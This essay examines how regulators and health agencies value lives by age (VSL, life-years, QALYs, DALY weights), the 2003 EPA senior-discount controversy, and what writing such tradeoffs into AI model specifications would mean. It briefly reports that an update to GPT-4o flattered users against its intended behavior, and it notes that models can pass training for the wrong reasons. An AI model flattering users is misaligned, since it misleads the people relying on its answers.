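# Public backlash to explicit life-value tradeoffs and what it means for AI specifications

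## What life-value tradeoffs and AI specifications are

A life-value tradeoff is a choice that gives up some people's survival, or some chance of it, for other people's survival or another good such as money. A transport department makes one when it decides which road to rebuild, a hospital when it decides which patients get scarce ventilators, and a health service when it turns down an expensive drug. Regulators and health agencies have sometimes published the weights they used in such choices. The public has often reacted angrily, especially when an agency gave less weight to the deaths of old people.

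Companies that build AI models now have a version of the same problem. Some publish a specification, a document that sets out how their model should behave and that they use to train and test it. People can ask these models who should get a scarce treatment, and a model working as an agent, which takes actions on someone's behalf, could end up distributing it. Developers have to decide what, if anything, to write about whose life should take priority.

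### Three kinds of tradeoff

Some life-value tradeoffs weigh lives against money. A safety rule that makes every new car slightly more expensive will prevent some deaths, and somebody has to judge whether preventing them is worth the added cost. Others weigh more lives against fewer, as when a rescue crew has time to reach a boat with five people aboard or a boat with one, but not both. Others weigh one person's life against another's because of age or group membership. If a 30-year-old and an 80-year-old both need the last ventilator, counting lives can't decide who gets it, because there is one life on each side.

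Real decisions tend to mix these tradeoffs. If a health service has a fixed budget, the money it saves by refusing to buy a drug for one patient will treat others. The decision then weighs that patient's life against other lives, even though it seems to weigh it against money. If the other patients are younger or more numerous, the decision also involves age and numbers.

### Why agencies cannot avoid them

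Suppose a regulator considers a rule on stronger guardrails that would cost $60 million, prevent ten deaths and have no other effects. Adopting the rule treats each prevented death as worth at least $6 million, while rejecting it on grounds of cost treats each as worth less. Either decision implies a limit on the value of preventing a death, even if no one at the agency has written a number down. Without a written number, a regulator can easily imply a high value in one rule and a low value in the next, and so spend a great deal to prevent one death while passing up the chance to prevent several for the same money.

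Some agencies therefore fix a figure in advance. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Economic Values Used in Analyses* lists a value of a statistical life (VSL), which the department applies to some of its proposed rules. A VSL is the amount of money a population would pay for small cuts in risk that together prevent one expected death. The department's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* put it at $9.6 million, a figure the department has since updated. At that value, the ten deaths in the guardrail example count for $96 million, and the rule passes. The guidance starts from the observation that people already weigh safety against other things when they choose a job or buy a product, and that governments pursue the same benefits when they invest or regulate.

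Tradeoffs are even harder to avoid when supplies are short. During an epidemic, a hospital with ten ventilators and fifteen patients who need one can't buy five more by the evening. Its doctors may choose patients by age, chance of recovery, order of arrival or lottery, but five people will go without under any of these rules. A lottery spares the hospital from ranking its patients, but it is still a rule about who gets to live, and it may save fewer lives or years of life than another rule would.

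### Statistical lives and identified people

The word "statistical" in "value of a statistical life" (VSL) matters because a statistical life is different from an identified person. If 100,000 people each face a 1-in-100,000 risk of dying from a pollutant, on average one of them will die, and nobody knows which. That expected death is a statistical life. An identified person is someone already known to be in danger, such as a miner trapped by a rockfall or a particular hospital patient.

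People respond very differently to identified victims and unidentified ones. When a small child, Jessica McClure, was trapped in a well in Texas, the public sent her family more than $700,000 for the rescue. The same money spent on preventive care could have saved hundreds of children who could not yet be identified, according to *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, a paper that follows an observation the economist Thomas Schelling made in 1968.

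Ritov and Garcia (2022), who studied ventilator rationing, report that people are more reluctant to take a ventilator from a patient whose name they know. They argue that this reluctance can lead to more deaths, or more years of life lost, when ventilators are scarce. They add that people tend to see changing the current arrangement as an action and keeping it as an omission, and may feel differently about the harm that follows from each. Philosophers disagree about whether favoring the known victim is a bias or a defensible moral view, so evidence of this preference doesn't settle whether it is justified.

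The distinction also affects how economists value a policy. *Statistical vs. Identified Lives in Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2007) explains that analysts usually assume risks are small and similar across a population. In practice, some people face more danger than others, and nobody knows exactly who. Better information about who is at risk doesn't change total expected welfare, but it can change the money value an analyst puts on the policy. Suppose each of the 100,000 people would pay $96 to remove the pollutant, for a total of $9.6 million. Then a test reveals the one person whom the pollutant will kill. The other 99,999 now have no reason of their own to pay anything, and the victim can pay no more than she has, although the policy still prevents one death. A VSL is therefore a poor guide to what society should spend on an identified patient, and economists don't offer it as one.

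Much like the regulator, a developer who writes a rule about lives doesn't know which individuals it will affect, but the model that later applies the rule may have a list of their names.

### What a specification is and who publishes one

Alan Chan, in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, defines model specs as "documents that describe intended model behaviour". He distinguishes them from system prompts, the instructions a model receives before a conversation starts. System prompts usually contain operational details, such as which tools the model can use. Developers usually write model specs for human readers, and the model may not have access to the text when it answers.

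OpenAI calls its specification the Model Spec and has revised it several times since the first version in 2024. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a small set of hard rules that users cannot override, a larger set of defaults that they can, and a "chain of command" for conflicts between instructions from OpenAI, developers who build on the model, and users. OpenAI states that the Model Spec's main audience is people. The latest version dates from October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that this version reorganizes the guidance around five values (faithfulness to human intent, minimizing harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care) and puts more stress on good judgment in cases the instructions don't cover.

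Anthropic calls its document a constitution and wrote it primarily for the model, Claude. The document explains its reasons at length and keeps fixed prohibitions for a few high-stakes matters, because Anthropic expects a model that understands why a principle exists to apply it better in unforeseen situations. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) describes OpenAI's approach as based on rules of action and Anthropic's as based on character and virtue, and he thinks the October revision widened the difference. He also complains that many of OpenAI's new examples have obvious answers and so give little help with difficult cases, which would include choices between lives.

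Other developers have been slower to publish specifications. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Behavior Specification Transparency* (2025) found no detailed specification available from Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba in November 2025. In September 2026, Microsoft published a 37-page draft meant to guide its models from 2027, according to Revell's *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (2026). The company opened the draft, Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, to public consultation.

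European regulation has a similar effect. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to giving regulators a specification for their most powerful models. It must cover the model's principles, how the model should prioritize among principles and instructions, the topics on which it should refuse, and the system prompt. Chan (2026), in *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, interprets this as requiring companies to settle only conflicts that could significantly affect large-scale risks. Settling every conflict would be a heavy burden, since he counts more than 800 possible conflicts between pairs of principles in OpenAI's Model Spec. That count leaves out conflicts within a single principle, such as a choice between two groups of patients. A model told to minimize harm could follow that instruction by saving either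 the larger group or the group with more years to live.

### How the text reaches the model

Developers have to train a model to follow the specification they publish, and they do this in several ways.

Claude itself uses Anthropic's constitution to produce material that can be used to train later versions. Anthropic says this includes conversations in which the constitution might matter, responses that fit its values, and rankings of possible responses. The rankings show most clearly how a sentence in the document can change behavior. For a training question about which of two patients should get the last ventilator, the model drafts several answers, a grader (which can be another copy of the model) ranks them by how well they fit the constitution, and training makes answers like the highest-ranked ones more likely. If the constitution contained a sentence on age, the grader would use it.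 Otherwise, the grader would have to rely on broader principles and whatever the model had already learned about age and death.

OpenAI also trains its models to follow the Model Spec. One technique it mentions is deliberative alignment, in which a model learns the text of the rules and practices reasoning from them before it answers. OpenAI then tests the model with Model Spec Evals, a set of scenarios meant to cover as many of the document's statements as possible with a few examples each. Chan observes that an evaluator can check a ban on certain content more easily than a balance between two competing principles.

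A specification can influence a model's behavior even when no one gives the model the text. It records what the company intends, which influences the behaviors the company decides to train, and it gives staff a standard for spotting faults. In one case Chan cites, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after finding that the model flattered users in ways that conflicted with the behavior the company intended. Some developers also put principles directly into the system prompt, which the model receives as input.

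None of this guarantees that the model will follow the document. OpenAI says that training may lag behind the latest text, may accidentally teach the wrong behavior, and can never cover every situation. A model can also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons and then behave wrongly in new situations. In October, OpenAI repeated that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, according to *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026). Choices between lives seem especially prone to these problems because they are rare in ordinary use and take many forms.

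### Where a model might meet such a choice

Conversation is the mildest setting for these tradeoffs. A student might ask whether a doctor should save one child or two pensioners, or a daughter might ask whether her father's age should count against him on a transplant list. A model that talks with millions of people may persuade many of them, but the person asking still decides what to do.

Drafting gives the model more influence. A hospital administrator might ask for a triage protocol for the next epidemic, and the model might add age as a tie-breaker because many of its training documents include one. If the administrator misses or approves the clause, hospital staff will later use it to decide real cases. The patients are all statistical when the protocol is written, which makes the clause easier to write and to overlook.

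An agent that distributes something makes the choice itself. OpenAI expects agents to fill in details that their instructions leave open while controlling side effects, and it advises them to prefer reversible steps. Dispatching a scarce drug can't be reversed once the patients who went without it have died. In a passage of the October Spec that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI also tells the model to treat side effects as real even when a task looks like a simulation or an evaluation.

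### An invented case: Plan A and Plan B

In this invented case, an AI agent manages a fixed stock of a treatment and must send all of it to one of two groups. Everyone who gets the treatment lives out the years shown, and everyone else dies immediately. The agent knows how many people each choice would save and their ages, but not their names.

| | People saved | Age | Years left each | Life-years saved |
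|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 8 | 80 | 8 | 64 |
| Plan B | 3 | 30 | 50 | 150 |

An agent that counts lives picks Plan A, which saves eight people rather than three, while an agent that counts life-years picks Plan B, which saves 150 life-years rather than 64. Both calculations are correct, and no further medical fact would settle the disagreement, which is about what to count.

Other positions fall in between. Let a younger life count as 1 and an older life as some fraction *w*. Plan A is then worth 8*w* and Plan B is worth 3, so the agent should choose Plan A if *w* is above 0.375 and Plan B if it is below. An agent that counts each older life as half a younger one still picks Plan A, by 4 to 3. Counting life-years discounts older lives much more steeply, since 8 years against 50 gives a *w* of 0.16, which makes Plan A worth 1.28 against Plan B's 3. Two people can therefore agree that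 age should matter and still send the treatment to different groups.

The developer can write the agent's specification in one of three ways. It can state the tradeoff openly, for instance by telling the model to count every life equally or to count life-years. It can stay silent on the tradeoff, so that the agent chooses between the plans based on its general principles and training. Or it can require refusal by telling the model not to rank lives, so that the agent declines to judge whether the eight or the three should come first.

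## How age changes the value placed on a life

Anyone who wants to count an 80-year-old's death for less than a 30-year-old's has to decide how much less. Economists usually start from the value of a statistical life (VSL) and adjust it for age, but the result depends heavily on the method. For an American aged 75, a starting VSL of $12 million can stay the same or fall to $5.1 million or $3.6 million.

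### From a small risk to the value of a life

If each of the 100,000 people in the earlier pollutant example would pay $120 instead of $96 to remove a 1-in-100,000 risk of death, the VSL rises from $9.6 million to $12 million. Dividing one person's $120 by the 1-in-100,000 risk also gives $12 million.

The $12 million VSL in this example describes what people would give up for slightly more safety of their own, not a sum they would accept in exchange for their lives. Robinson, Sullivan and Shogren (2020) point out in *Do the Benefits of COVID-19 Policies Exceed the Costs?* that people often misread the VSL as the value a government places on saving someone. They trace the method to two premises, that each person is the best judge of their own welfare and that a policy's effect on society is the sum of its effects on individuals. Someone can understand the figure and still reject either premise.

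Most estimates of the value of a statistical life (VSL) come from wages. Dangerous jobs tend to pay more than safe ones that need similar skills. If workers accept an extra 1 in 10,000 risk of death each year for an extra $1,200, they are trading risk for money at $12 million per expected death. *A Tale of the Tails* (Kniesner and Viscusi, 2024) reports the same average from American labor-market studies, in 2022 dollars. Federal agencies generally apply one average VSL to people of all ages.

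### Pricing a year instead of a life

A single VSL treats a death at 25 and a death at 85 as equal losses, although the 25-year-old loses far more time. The value of a statistical life year (VSLY) prices the time instead:

VSLY = r × VSL / (1 − (1 + r)^−L)

Here *r* is the discount rate, the percentage by which a benefit counts for less with each year it is delayed, and *L* is the number of years the person has left. The formula treats the VSL as the present value of *L* equal yearly amounts. At a 3% discount rate, a year of life ten years from now counts for about three-quarters as much as a year now.

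An American aged 40 can expect to live about 39 more years, which discounting at 3% reduces to 22.8. Dividing a value of a statistical life (VSL) of $12 million by 22.8 gives a value of a statistical life-year (VSLY) of about $526,000. An American aged 75 can expect to live 11.6 more years, or 9.7 after discounting. If a year is worth the same at both ages, the 75-year-old's VSL is 9.7 times $526,000, or about $5.1 million.

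Without discounting, VSL falls more steeply with age. The 75-year-old has 30% as many years left as the 40-year-old, so the VSL falls from $12 million to about $3.6 million. Discounting raises the relative value of older people's lives because it reduces the value of distant years most, and only the young have many of those. The undiscounted method also gives a newborn a VSL of nearly $24 million, four times the wage-based estimate for an 18-year-old.

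Both calculations assume that a year has the same money value at every age. Robinson and colleagues find no support for that assumption in theory or in data. In the wage estimates that Kniesner and Viscusi report, the VSLY peaks at age 54, at $686,000, and is higher at 62 than at 39. People with less time left seem to pay more for each remaining year. An agency that uses a constant VSLY is therefore making a moral judgment that years should count equally, and can't present that judgment as a summary of what people would pay.

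### What people of different ages would pay

The alternative is to estimate a separate VSL for each age from the behavior of people that age. Aldy and Viscusi (2008), in *Adjusting the Value of a Statistical Life for Age and Cohort Effects*, did this by comparing wages with the risk of death for workers in different age groups. In 2022 dollars, their estimates rise from $6.1 million at 18 to $14.3 million at 46, then fall to $9.4 million at 62. Earnings follow a similar curve over a working life, which suggests that VSL partly depends on what people can afford.

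How far the VSL falls at older ages depends heavily on whether the estimate adjusts for year of birth. When Aldy and Viscusi looked only at workers in 2000, the VSL of those aged 55 to 62 was about a third of the peak. But those workers belonged to an earlier generation with different lifetime incomes. When Aldy and Viscusi adjusted for year of birth, the VSL at 62 was about two-thirds of the peak.

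Robinson and colleagues showed how much the choice of method matters by applying several methods to American COVID-19 deaths up to the end of May 2020. About four-fifths of those who died were 65 or over. A single VSL gave $10.63 million per death, and a constant VSLY gave $4.47 million. The inverted U gave $8.31 million with the adjustment for year of birth and $4.18 million without it. For the last two figures, they had to assume that the VSL stays flat after age 62, because the wage data stop there.

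The evidence on people past working age is conflicting. *Mortality-Risk Valuation and Age* (Krupnick, 2007) reviewed 36 survey studies and found them split on whether older people would pay less to reduce their risk of death. One survey on asthma treatments, described by Kniesner and Viscusi, found values between $6 million and $10 million from age 23 to 75, then a sharp fall to $4.9 million at 85. *The Value of Statistical Life for Seniors* (Ketcham, Kuminoff and Saha, 2024) instead used the amounts that Americans over 66 spend on medical services that reduce their risk of dying, and estimated an average VSL of about $1 million. With estimates as far apart as $1 million and $9.4 million, research on willingness to pay has not settled the value of an old person's safety.

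Children's lives are also hard to value because children don't take dangerous jobs or have much money, so researchers study what parents would pay to protect them. The Regulatory Review's *COVID-19 and Uncertainties in the Value Per Statistical Life* (2020) puts the value for children at up to twice that for middle-aged adults. Kniesner and Viscusi think the evidence is too inconsistent to justify any premium. In one French survey, parents valued reducing a risk to their child 2.6 times as much as reducing the same risk to themselves, but they also valued reducing it for another adult in the household 2.5 times as much.

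### Weighting years by health and by age

Health agencies often compare treatments without putting a price on life, usually by counting quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). QALYs are years of life multiplied by a health weight, which runs from 0 for death to 1 for full health. Ten years at a weight of 0.7 equal 7 QALYs. A treatment adds 4 QALYs if it gives a patient four more years in full health, or if it raises the patient's health weight from 0.5 to 0.7 for 20 years.

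The QALY has no term for age, but it usually favors the young, who have more years left and tend to be healthier. It also favors people without disabilities. *The Global Burden of Disease concept*, a World Health Organization guide, gives paraplegia a severity of 0.57, which corresponds to a health weight of 0.43. At that weight, saving a 30-year-old with paraplegia and 50 years to live yields 21.5 QALYs, compared with 50 for someone the same age in full health. The guide says that such weights compare states of health and imply nothing about how much society values the person. That is a fair reading when choosing between two treatments for the same patient, but when choosing between two patients, the weight lowers the priority of the one with the disability.

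An agency that sets one price for every QALY faces a related difficulty. *Health Risk and the Value of Life* (Bauer, Lakdawalla and Reif, 2023) estimates that sick adults would pay more than twice as much per QALY as healthy adults to reduce their risk of death.

The disability-adjusted life year (DALY) turns the scale around and measures health lost: years lost to early death plus years lived with disability, weighted by severity. Researchers developed it for the Global Burden of Disease study, which compares the harm done by different diseases around the world. Early versions of the study also weighted each year by the age at which a person lives it:

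weight at age x = C·x·e^(−βx)

The researchers set β at 0.04 to match the pattern in surveys of public preferences, and set C at 0.1658 so that the weights would not change the world's total DALYs. The weight peaks at 1.52 at age 25, which is 1/β, stays above 1 from about age 8 to the mid-fifties, and falls to 0.54 by age 80. *Global Burden of Disease and Risk Factors* (Lopez, Mathers, Ezzati and colleagues, 2006) reports that people aged 60 and over in low- and middle-income countries bore 21% of the disease burden without the weights and 13% with them.

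*Quantifying the burden of disease* (Murray, 1994) justified the weights on the grounds that children and the elderly depend on the adults in between. This makes a year of life more valuable when other people rely on the person living it, which is different from counting how many years someone has left. The problem is that it values people partly for their usefulness. Applied consistently, the argument would also distinguish between a parent and a childless adult of the same age, which the formula doesn't do. The study's 2010 edition no longer used the weights, apparently in response to criticism.

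### Asking the public to choose

*Preferences for Life Saving Programs* (Cropper, Aydede and Portney, 1994) reports a 1991 telephone survey of a national sample of 1,000 households. Respondents had to choose between two medical programs that cost the same, when there was money for only one. The first would save 200 people from diseases that kill 20-year-olds. The second would save people from diseases that kill 60-year-olds, and the number saved varied from 100 to 6,000. A follow-up question changed the number of 60-year-olds saved to make the rejected program more attractive. Other respondents chose between saving 60-year-olds and 40-year-olds, and those in a separate Washington-area poll chose between 60-year-olds and 30-year-olds.

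The median respondent treated one 20-year-old as equal to about seven 60-year-olds (eight in the paper's introduction), one 30-year-old as equal to eleven, and one 40-year-old as equal to seven. Cropper and colleagues estimated from these answers that the public would most like to save 28-year-olds.

Many respondents chose to save younger people even when saving older people would have saved more years of life. The program for 60-year-olds saved more years than the program for 20-year-olds once it saved more than 600 people, or three for every younger person. When it saved 1,000, 56% of respondents still chose the 200 younger people, and when it saved 6,000, 40% did. Some of that 40% may have believed that the young should always come first, and others may have paid little attention to the numbers.

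The respondent's own age did not affect the ratio, so the preference doesn't seem to come from young people favoring their own age group. Cropper and colleagues concede that a telephone interview of 12 to 15 minutes is an imperfect way to study such hard choices, and that the share choosing the young did not always change smoothly with the numbers. The surveys behind the DALY weights also mostly favored young adults, though they disagreed about how much. In the Moral Machine, a much larger online survey about whom a self-driving car should spare, people around the world tended to favor the young.

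These survey results place a much lower value on older people's lives than the wage data do. In Cropper's survey, a 60-year-old's life counts for about a seventh as much as a 40-year-old's, while the wage estimates put the value of a 62-year-old's life at two-thirds of the peak. The two methods measure different preferences, since a worker choosing a job considers his own safety and a survey respondent decides which strangers the government should save. A regulator who wants to follow the public's preferences has to decide which of the two to use.

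### Arguments over counting age

The case for a single value is that people don't become worth less as they grow older. Kniesner and Viscusi defend it as equal treatment and would have agencies use the average VSL in most decisions. But every rescue only postpones death, and a rule that counts lives treats a delay of a week the same as one of fifty years. If the eight people in Plan A had a month to live, the rule would still favor them over three people with fifty years ahead. Kniesner and Viscusi themselves make an exception for treatments that extend life only briefly, where they recommend an age-specific VSLY, but this exception requires a cutoff for what counts as brief.

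Counting years avoids that problem because it measures the time a rescue provides. But people who are already badly off often have less time left. If two 30-year-olds need the same treatment and one has a chronic illness that leaves her 20 years instead of 50, the rule gives her lower priority because of her illness. It also gives lower priority to people in poor countries, where lives are shorter. The Global Burden of Disease study therefore used one standard life expectancy for everyone, 80 years at birth for men and 82.5 for women, so that a death at 30 counts equally in Malawi and Japan. This protects the poor, but it no longer counts the years a rescue would actually save.

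The fair innings argument is based on how many years a person has already lived. Its premise is that everyone is entitled to roughly a normal lifespan, so someone who has lived 80 years has received it, while someone who dies at 30 has been cheated. This often gives the same answer as counting the years a person has left, but not always. If an 80-year-old in remarkable health has 12 years left and a 30-year-old with heart disease has 10, counting years slightly favors the 80-year-old, while fair innings clearly favors the 30-year-old. Kniesner and Viscusi, who are critical of the idea, describe how its supporters used it during COVID-19 to argue for keeping scarce ventilators from older patients.

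Everyone who lives long enough passes through every age, so a rule that favors the young, unlike one that favors a race or sex, can treat people equally over their whole lives. Murray and a colleague made this point in defense of the DALY weights. It works less well for people who are already old when the rule begins, since they get lower priority now without having had the rule's protection when they were young. A more basic objection is that the number of years someone has lived is a poor measure of whether they have had a fair share of life. A 75-year-old woman who has spent most of her life in poverty and illness would count as having had her share, and a richer man of 50 would get priority over her.

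Using willingness to pay spares officials from deciding whose life matters more, because the values come from the people at risk. But what people will pay depends on what they have. Wage-based estimates of the value of a life rise from $6.1 million at age 18 to $14.3 million at 46 because 18-year-olds earn less, not because they value survival less than half as much. Agencies avoid the worst of this problem by using one average for rich and poor, and most also use one for all ages. If they don't let income lower the value placed on a poor person's safety, they need another reason to let it lower the value placed on a young or retired person's.

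### Plans A and B under each method

The agent in the earlier example can save either eight 80-year-olds with 8 years left each (Plan A) or three 30-year-olds with 50 years left each. Each method implies a weight for an older life relative to a younger life, which counts as 1. Plan A has the higher total value if that weight is above 3/8, or 0.375.

| Method | Weight of one older life | Plan A (8 people) | Plan B (3 people) | Choice |
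|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single VSL | 1 | 8 | 3 | A |
| Wage-based VSL, age 62 against age 46 | 0.66 | 5.26 | 3 | A |
| 37% senior discount | 0.63 | 5.04 | 3 | A |
| Constant VSLY, discounted at 3% | 0.27 | 2.18 | 3 | B |
| Life-years, undiscounted | 0.16 | 1.28 | 3 | B |
| Cropper and colleagues, age 60 against age 30 | 0.09 | 0.73 | 3 | B |
| Life-years with DALY age weights, undiscounted | 0.08 | 0.61 | 3 | B |

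The weights in the wage and survey rows come from younger people, since neither source covers 80-year-olds. Adjusting the years for health would probably favor Plan B further. If the health weight were 0.75 for the older group and 0.95 for the younger group, Plan A would yield 48 quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) and Plan B would yield 142.5.

The U.S. Environmental Protection Agency applied the 37% discount to people over 65 in an air pollution analysis, until a public outcry made it back down in 2003. Under that discount, the treatment here still goes to the older group, because 8 × 0.63 is 5.04, which is more than 3. The discount would have to exceed 62.5% for the treatment to go to the younger group. Counting life-years amounts to a discount of 84%, although it sounds much milder than a "senior discount".

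The discount rate can also reverse the choice. At 3%, a constant VSLY of $526,000 makes Plan A worth $29.5 million and Plan B worth $40.6 million. Above about 5.5%, Plan A is worth more, because the younger group's later decades count for much less. For many years, analysts of health and social policy commonly used 5%, just below that rate.

If the agent values lives by willingness to pay, the outcome depends on which study it uses. At the $9.4 million that wage data give for a 62-year-old, the eight older people are worth $75.2 million, while the three younger ones are worth at most $42.9 million, even at the peak value of $14.3 million each. At the $1 million that Ketcham and colleagues found, the eight are worth $8 million, less than one younger person at the $12 million average.

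## American safety regulators and the price of a life

The 37% senior discount in the comparison of Plans A and B comes from an analysis that the U.S. Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published in September 2002. The agency was arguing for the Clear Skies Act, a bill from President George W. Bush's administration to cut power plants' emissions of sulfur dioxide, nitrogen oxides and mercury by about 70%. Nearly all of the expected benefits came from preventing early deaths from fine particles, which are small enough to reach deep into the lungs. People over 65 made up about three-quarters of those deaths, according to Kniesner and Viscusi, so the value assigned to an older person's life could greatly change the result.

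### Two estimates of the same bill

EPA's *Technical Addendum* (2002) gives two estimates, in 1999 dollars, of the value of the bill's health benefits in 2020. The Base Estimate, which followed the agency's usual method, was $93 billion, and the Alternative Estimate was $11.2 billion. Both were higher than the expected cost of $6.5 billion, so the bill was worth passing by either estimate.

The EPA used a value of a statistical life (VSL) of $6 million for everyone in its Base Estimate. That was the average of 26 studies, most of which compared wages in safer and more dangerous jobs. The agency's outside science advisers had told it to adjust the VSL only for the timing of a risk, which ruled out adjusting it for age. Under the Base Estimate, the bill would prevent 11,900 deaths in 2020.

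For the Alternative Estimate, the EPA changed four assumptions about deaths:

- It counted only people who die within days or weeks of breathing polluted air, which cut the number of deaths prevented to 7,200.
- It used only the five studies that had asked people what they would pay for safety, which lowered the VSL to $3.7 million.
- It multiplied that value by 0.63 for people over 70, which gave them a VSL of $2.3 million. (In other parts of the calculation, the dividing line is 65.)
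- It counted years of life instead of whole lives, and assumed that most victims would otherwise have lived only five more years, or six months if they had chronic lung disease.

The 0.63 came from a 1982 British survey by the economist Michael Jones-Lee on what people would pay for safer roads. His results, published in a 1989 book, implied that a 70-year-old would pay 63% as much as a 40-year-old. Later results from Jones-Lee and colleagues put the figure at 92%. The EPA chose the lower figure "to show the maximum impact of the age adjustment".

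### How much of the gap came from age

The two estimates differ by about $82 billion, and most of that difference came from assumptions other than the senior discount. The table starts with the value of prevented deaths in the Base Estimate and changes one assumption at a time. The first and last totals are the EPA's own, and those in between are calculated from the inputs it published.

| Assumption changed | Value of deaths prevented in 2020 | Reduction |
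|---|---|---|
| None (Base Estimate) | $89 billion | |
| Count only deaths soon after exposure | $54 billion | $35 billion |
| Lower the VSL from $6 million to $3.7 million | $34 billion | $20 billion |
| Count only the years lost | $14 billion | $20 billion |
| Apply the 0.63 age factor | $9 billion | $5 billion |

The rest of the gap, about $2 billion, comes from chronic bronchitis. In the Alternative Estimate, the EPA valued it by the cost of the illness instead of by what people would pay to avoid it. By this calculation, the age factor explains about 6% of the gap.

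The EPA's corrections also support this conclusion. In May 2003, the agency recalculated the Alternative Estimate using new methods from its draft analysis of a rule on diesel engines. The total for 2020, which includes benefits such as clearer views in national parks, rose from $14 billion to $19 billion. In the errata to the draft's chapter *Cost-Benefit Analysis*, the EPA applied the $3.7 million VSL at every age, and the value of the deaths prevented in 2020 rose from $5.0 billion to $7.2 billion.

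The age factor looks small partly because it comes last in the table, after the other assumptions have shrunk the total. If the EPA had applied it first, a 37% cut to three-quarters of the deaths would have taken about $25 billion off the Base Estimate. The agency also tested a VSL that varied more finely with age, keeping the other Base assumptions. Total benefits fell by $40 billion (41%) using the Jones-Lee results from 1989, and by $8 billion (8%) using those from 1993. An age adjustment could therefore be large, but its size depended mostly on which British survey the agency picked.

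Dropping the discount did not close the gap between the two estimates. EPA's *Technical Addendum* (2003), a new analysis from that September, puts the bill's total benefits in 2020 at $113 billion under the Base Estimate and $23 billion under the Alternative Estimate, which no longer included the discount.

### The protests and the retreat

The anger reached the EPA while its officials were touring the country to ask older people how the agency could protect them better, as part of an Aging Initiative started by its head, Christie Whitman. At the session in Los Angeles, some demonstrators wore stickers that read "Senior Discount, 37% Off", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Placing Lower Value on Senior Lives Stirs Anger*. Jim Dawson, a 67-year-old activist who had brought his 87-year-old mother in her wheelchair, asked what family would put a price on a grandparent's life. Another campaigner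 warned that older people would remember the discount when they voted, even if the government withdrew it.

In Baltimore, someone handed out a leaflet headed "Seniors are Worth 3/5 of a Person". Reason's *Cost of Living* explains the heading as a reference to the clause on counting slaves in the original U.S. Constitution. Whitman renounced the discount at the Baltimore session on May 7, 2003, saying that the EPA "will not, I repeat, not, use an age-adjusted analysis in decision making".

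That did not settle the matter, because the idea had not come from her agency but, Whitman indicated, from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB). John Graham, who ran the OMB office that reviews major regulations, told *The New York Times* that the formula raised technical concerns but that the overall approach was valid. In a May 20 letter that appears in the Senate Governmental Affairs Committee's *Administration Policy Shows No Respect For Seniors* (2003), Senator Joe Lieberman asked Graham whether he or Whitman spoke for the administration and where else officials had used the discount. They had already applied it to a rule on snowmobile pollution.

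On May 30, Graham gave way and advised federal agencies in a memo to stop using the age factor, so that the VSL would be the same for people of all ages. But he still wanted them to present their results by life-years as well as by lives, and to use a higher value per year for older people, according to advice quoted in Center for Effective Government's *Graham Advises Agencies on Valuing Lives of Seniors* (2003). That September, OMB took a similar position in Circular A-4, its guide to regulatory analysis. The Congressional Research Service's *How Agencies Monetize “Statistical Lives” Expected to Be Saved By Regulations* says the circular tells agencies not to vary the VSL by age, but to consider giving estimates in life-years as well.

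### Why a higher value per year did not help

During the protests, Graham had responded in an email to the Los Angeles Times, pointing out that recent rules valued each year of life at $273,000 for older people and only $172,000 for people under 65. He wrote that the life-years of the elderly "are precious".

The EPA published slightly lower values for Clear Skies, $258,000 for each year of an older person's life and $163,000 for each year of a younger person's, and explained how it got them. It spread $2.3 million over the 10 years it expected an older person to have left, and $3.7 million over 35 years for a younger one. The older person's total was smaller, but each year was worth more because there were fewer of them.

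The agency then assumed that nearly every victim lost five years, whatever their age. In 2020, those five years came to $1.6 million for an older person and $1.0 million for a younger one. An older person's death therefore counted for 60% more than a younger person's, although the analysis became notorious for devaluing the old. Lieberman wrote that the administration had valued people over 70 at 37% less than everyone else, which was true of the VSL used in the calculation but not of the resulting values.

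Critics still had reasons to be unimpressed. In the Base Estimate, the EPA valued preventing anyone's death in 2020 at about $7.5 million, after adjusting for rising incomes and for delays between exposure and death. The Alternative Estimate cut that value by almost 80% for an older person. The cut was even larger for a younger person, but that did little to reassure older people who wanted cleaner air.

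The Center for Effective Government, then called OMB Watch, objected more generally that older people's totals usually come out lower, even if each year counts for more, because they have fewer years left. If agencies raised the value per year until it no longer mattered whether someone had 10 years left or 50, the group argued, counting years would be pointless. The objection is right about most rules that count the years people actually have left, but it doesn't apply to the Clear Skies calculation, where everyone lost the same five years.

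Graham's answer was also much harder to follow than the charge. "37% off" fits on a sticker, and people can understand it without knowing how to spread a sum over a life expectancy.

### Evidence, principle and motive

Critics argued that the discount was poorly supported by evidence, wrong in principle, and intended to weaken regulation.

The charge about evidence was the easiest to prove. Jones-Lee told the *Miami Herald* that he "certainly wouldn't argue" for his 1982 figure. In April 2002, months before the EPA published its analysis, the research organization Resources for the Future released a study that found no meaningful difference by age in what Americans would pay for safety. Kniesner and Viscusi add that British incomes, pensions and health insurance differ too much from American ones for a British survey to be a good guide. But none of this shows that the right factor is 1. Reason,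 a libertarian magazine that defended age adjustment, pointed out that older people no longer have to save for a house or their children's education. If they pay only as much for safety as younger people with the same income, they may value it less. The EPA had a similar worry because the surveys accounted for people's income but not their wealth.

Jo Reed of AARP, the main American lobby for older people, objected to the discount on principle, calling it "flat-out discriminatory". Other critics objected to putting any price on life. The Center for Effective Government argued in its *Comments on OMB's Guidelines for Cost-Benefit Analysis* that methods for putting a dollar value on saved lives are "value laden", even though the phrase "cost-benefit analysis" sounds neutral.

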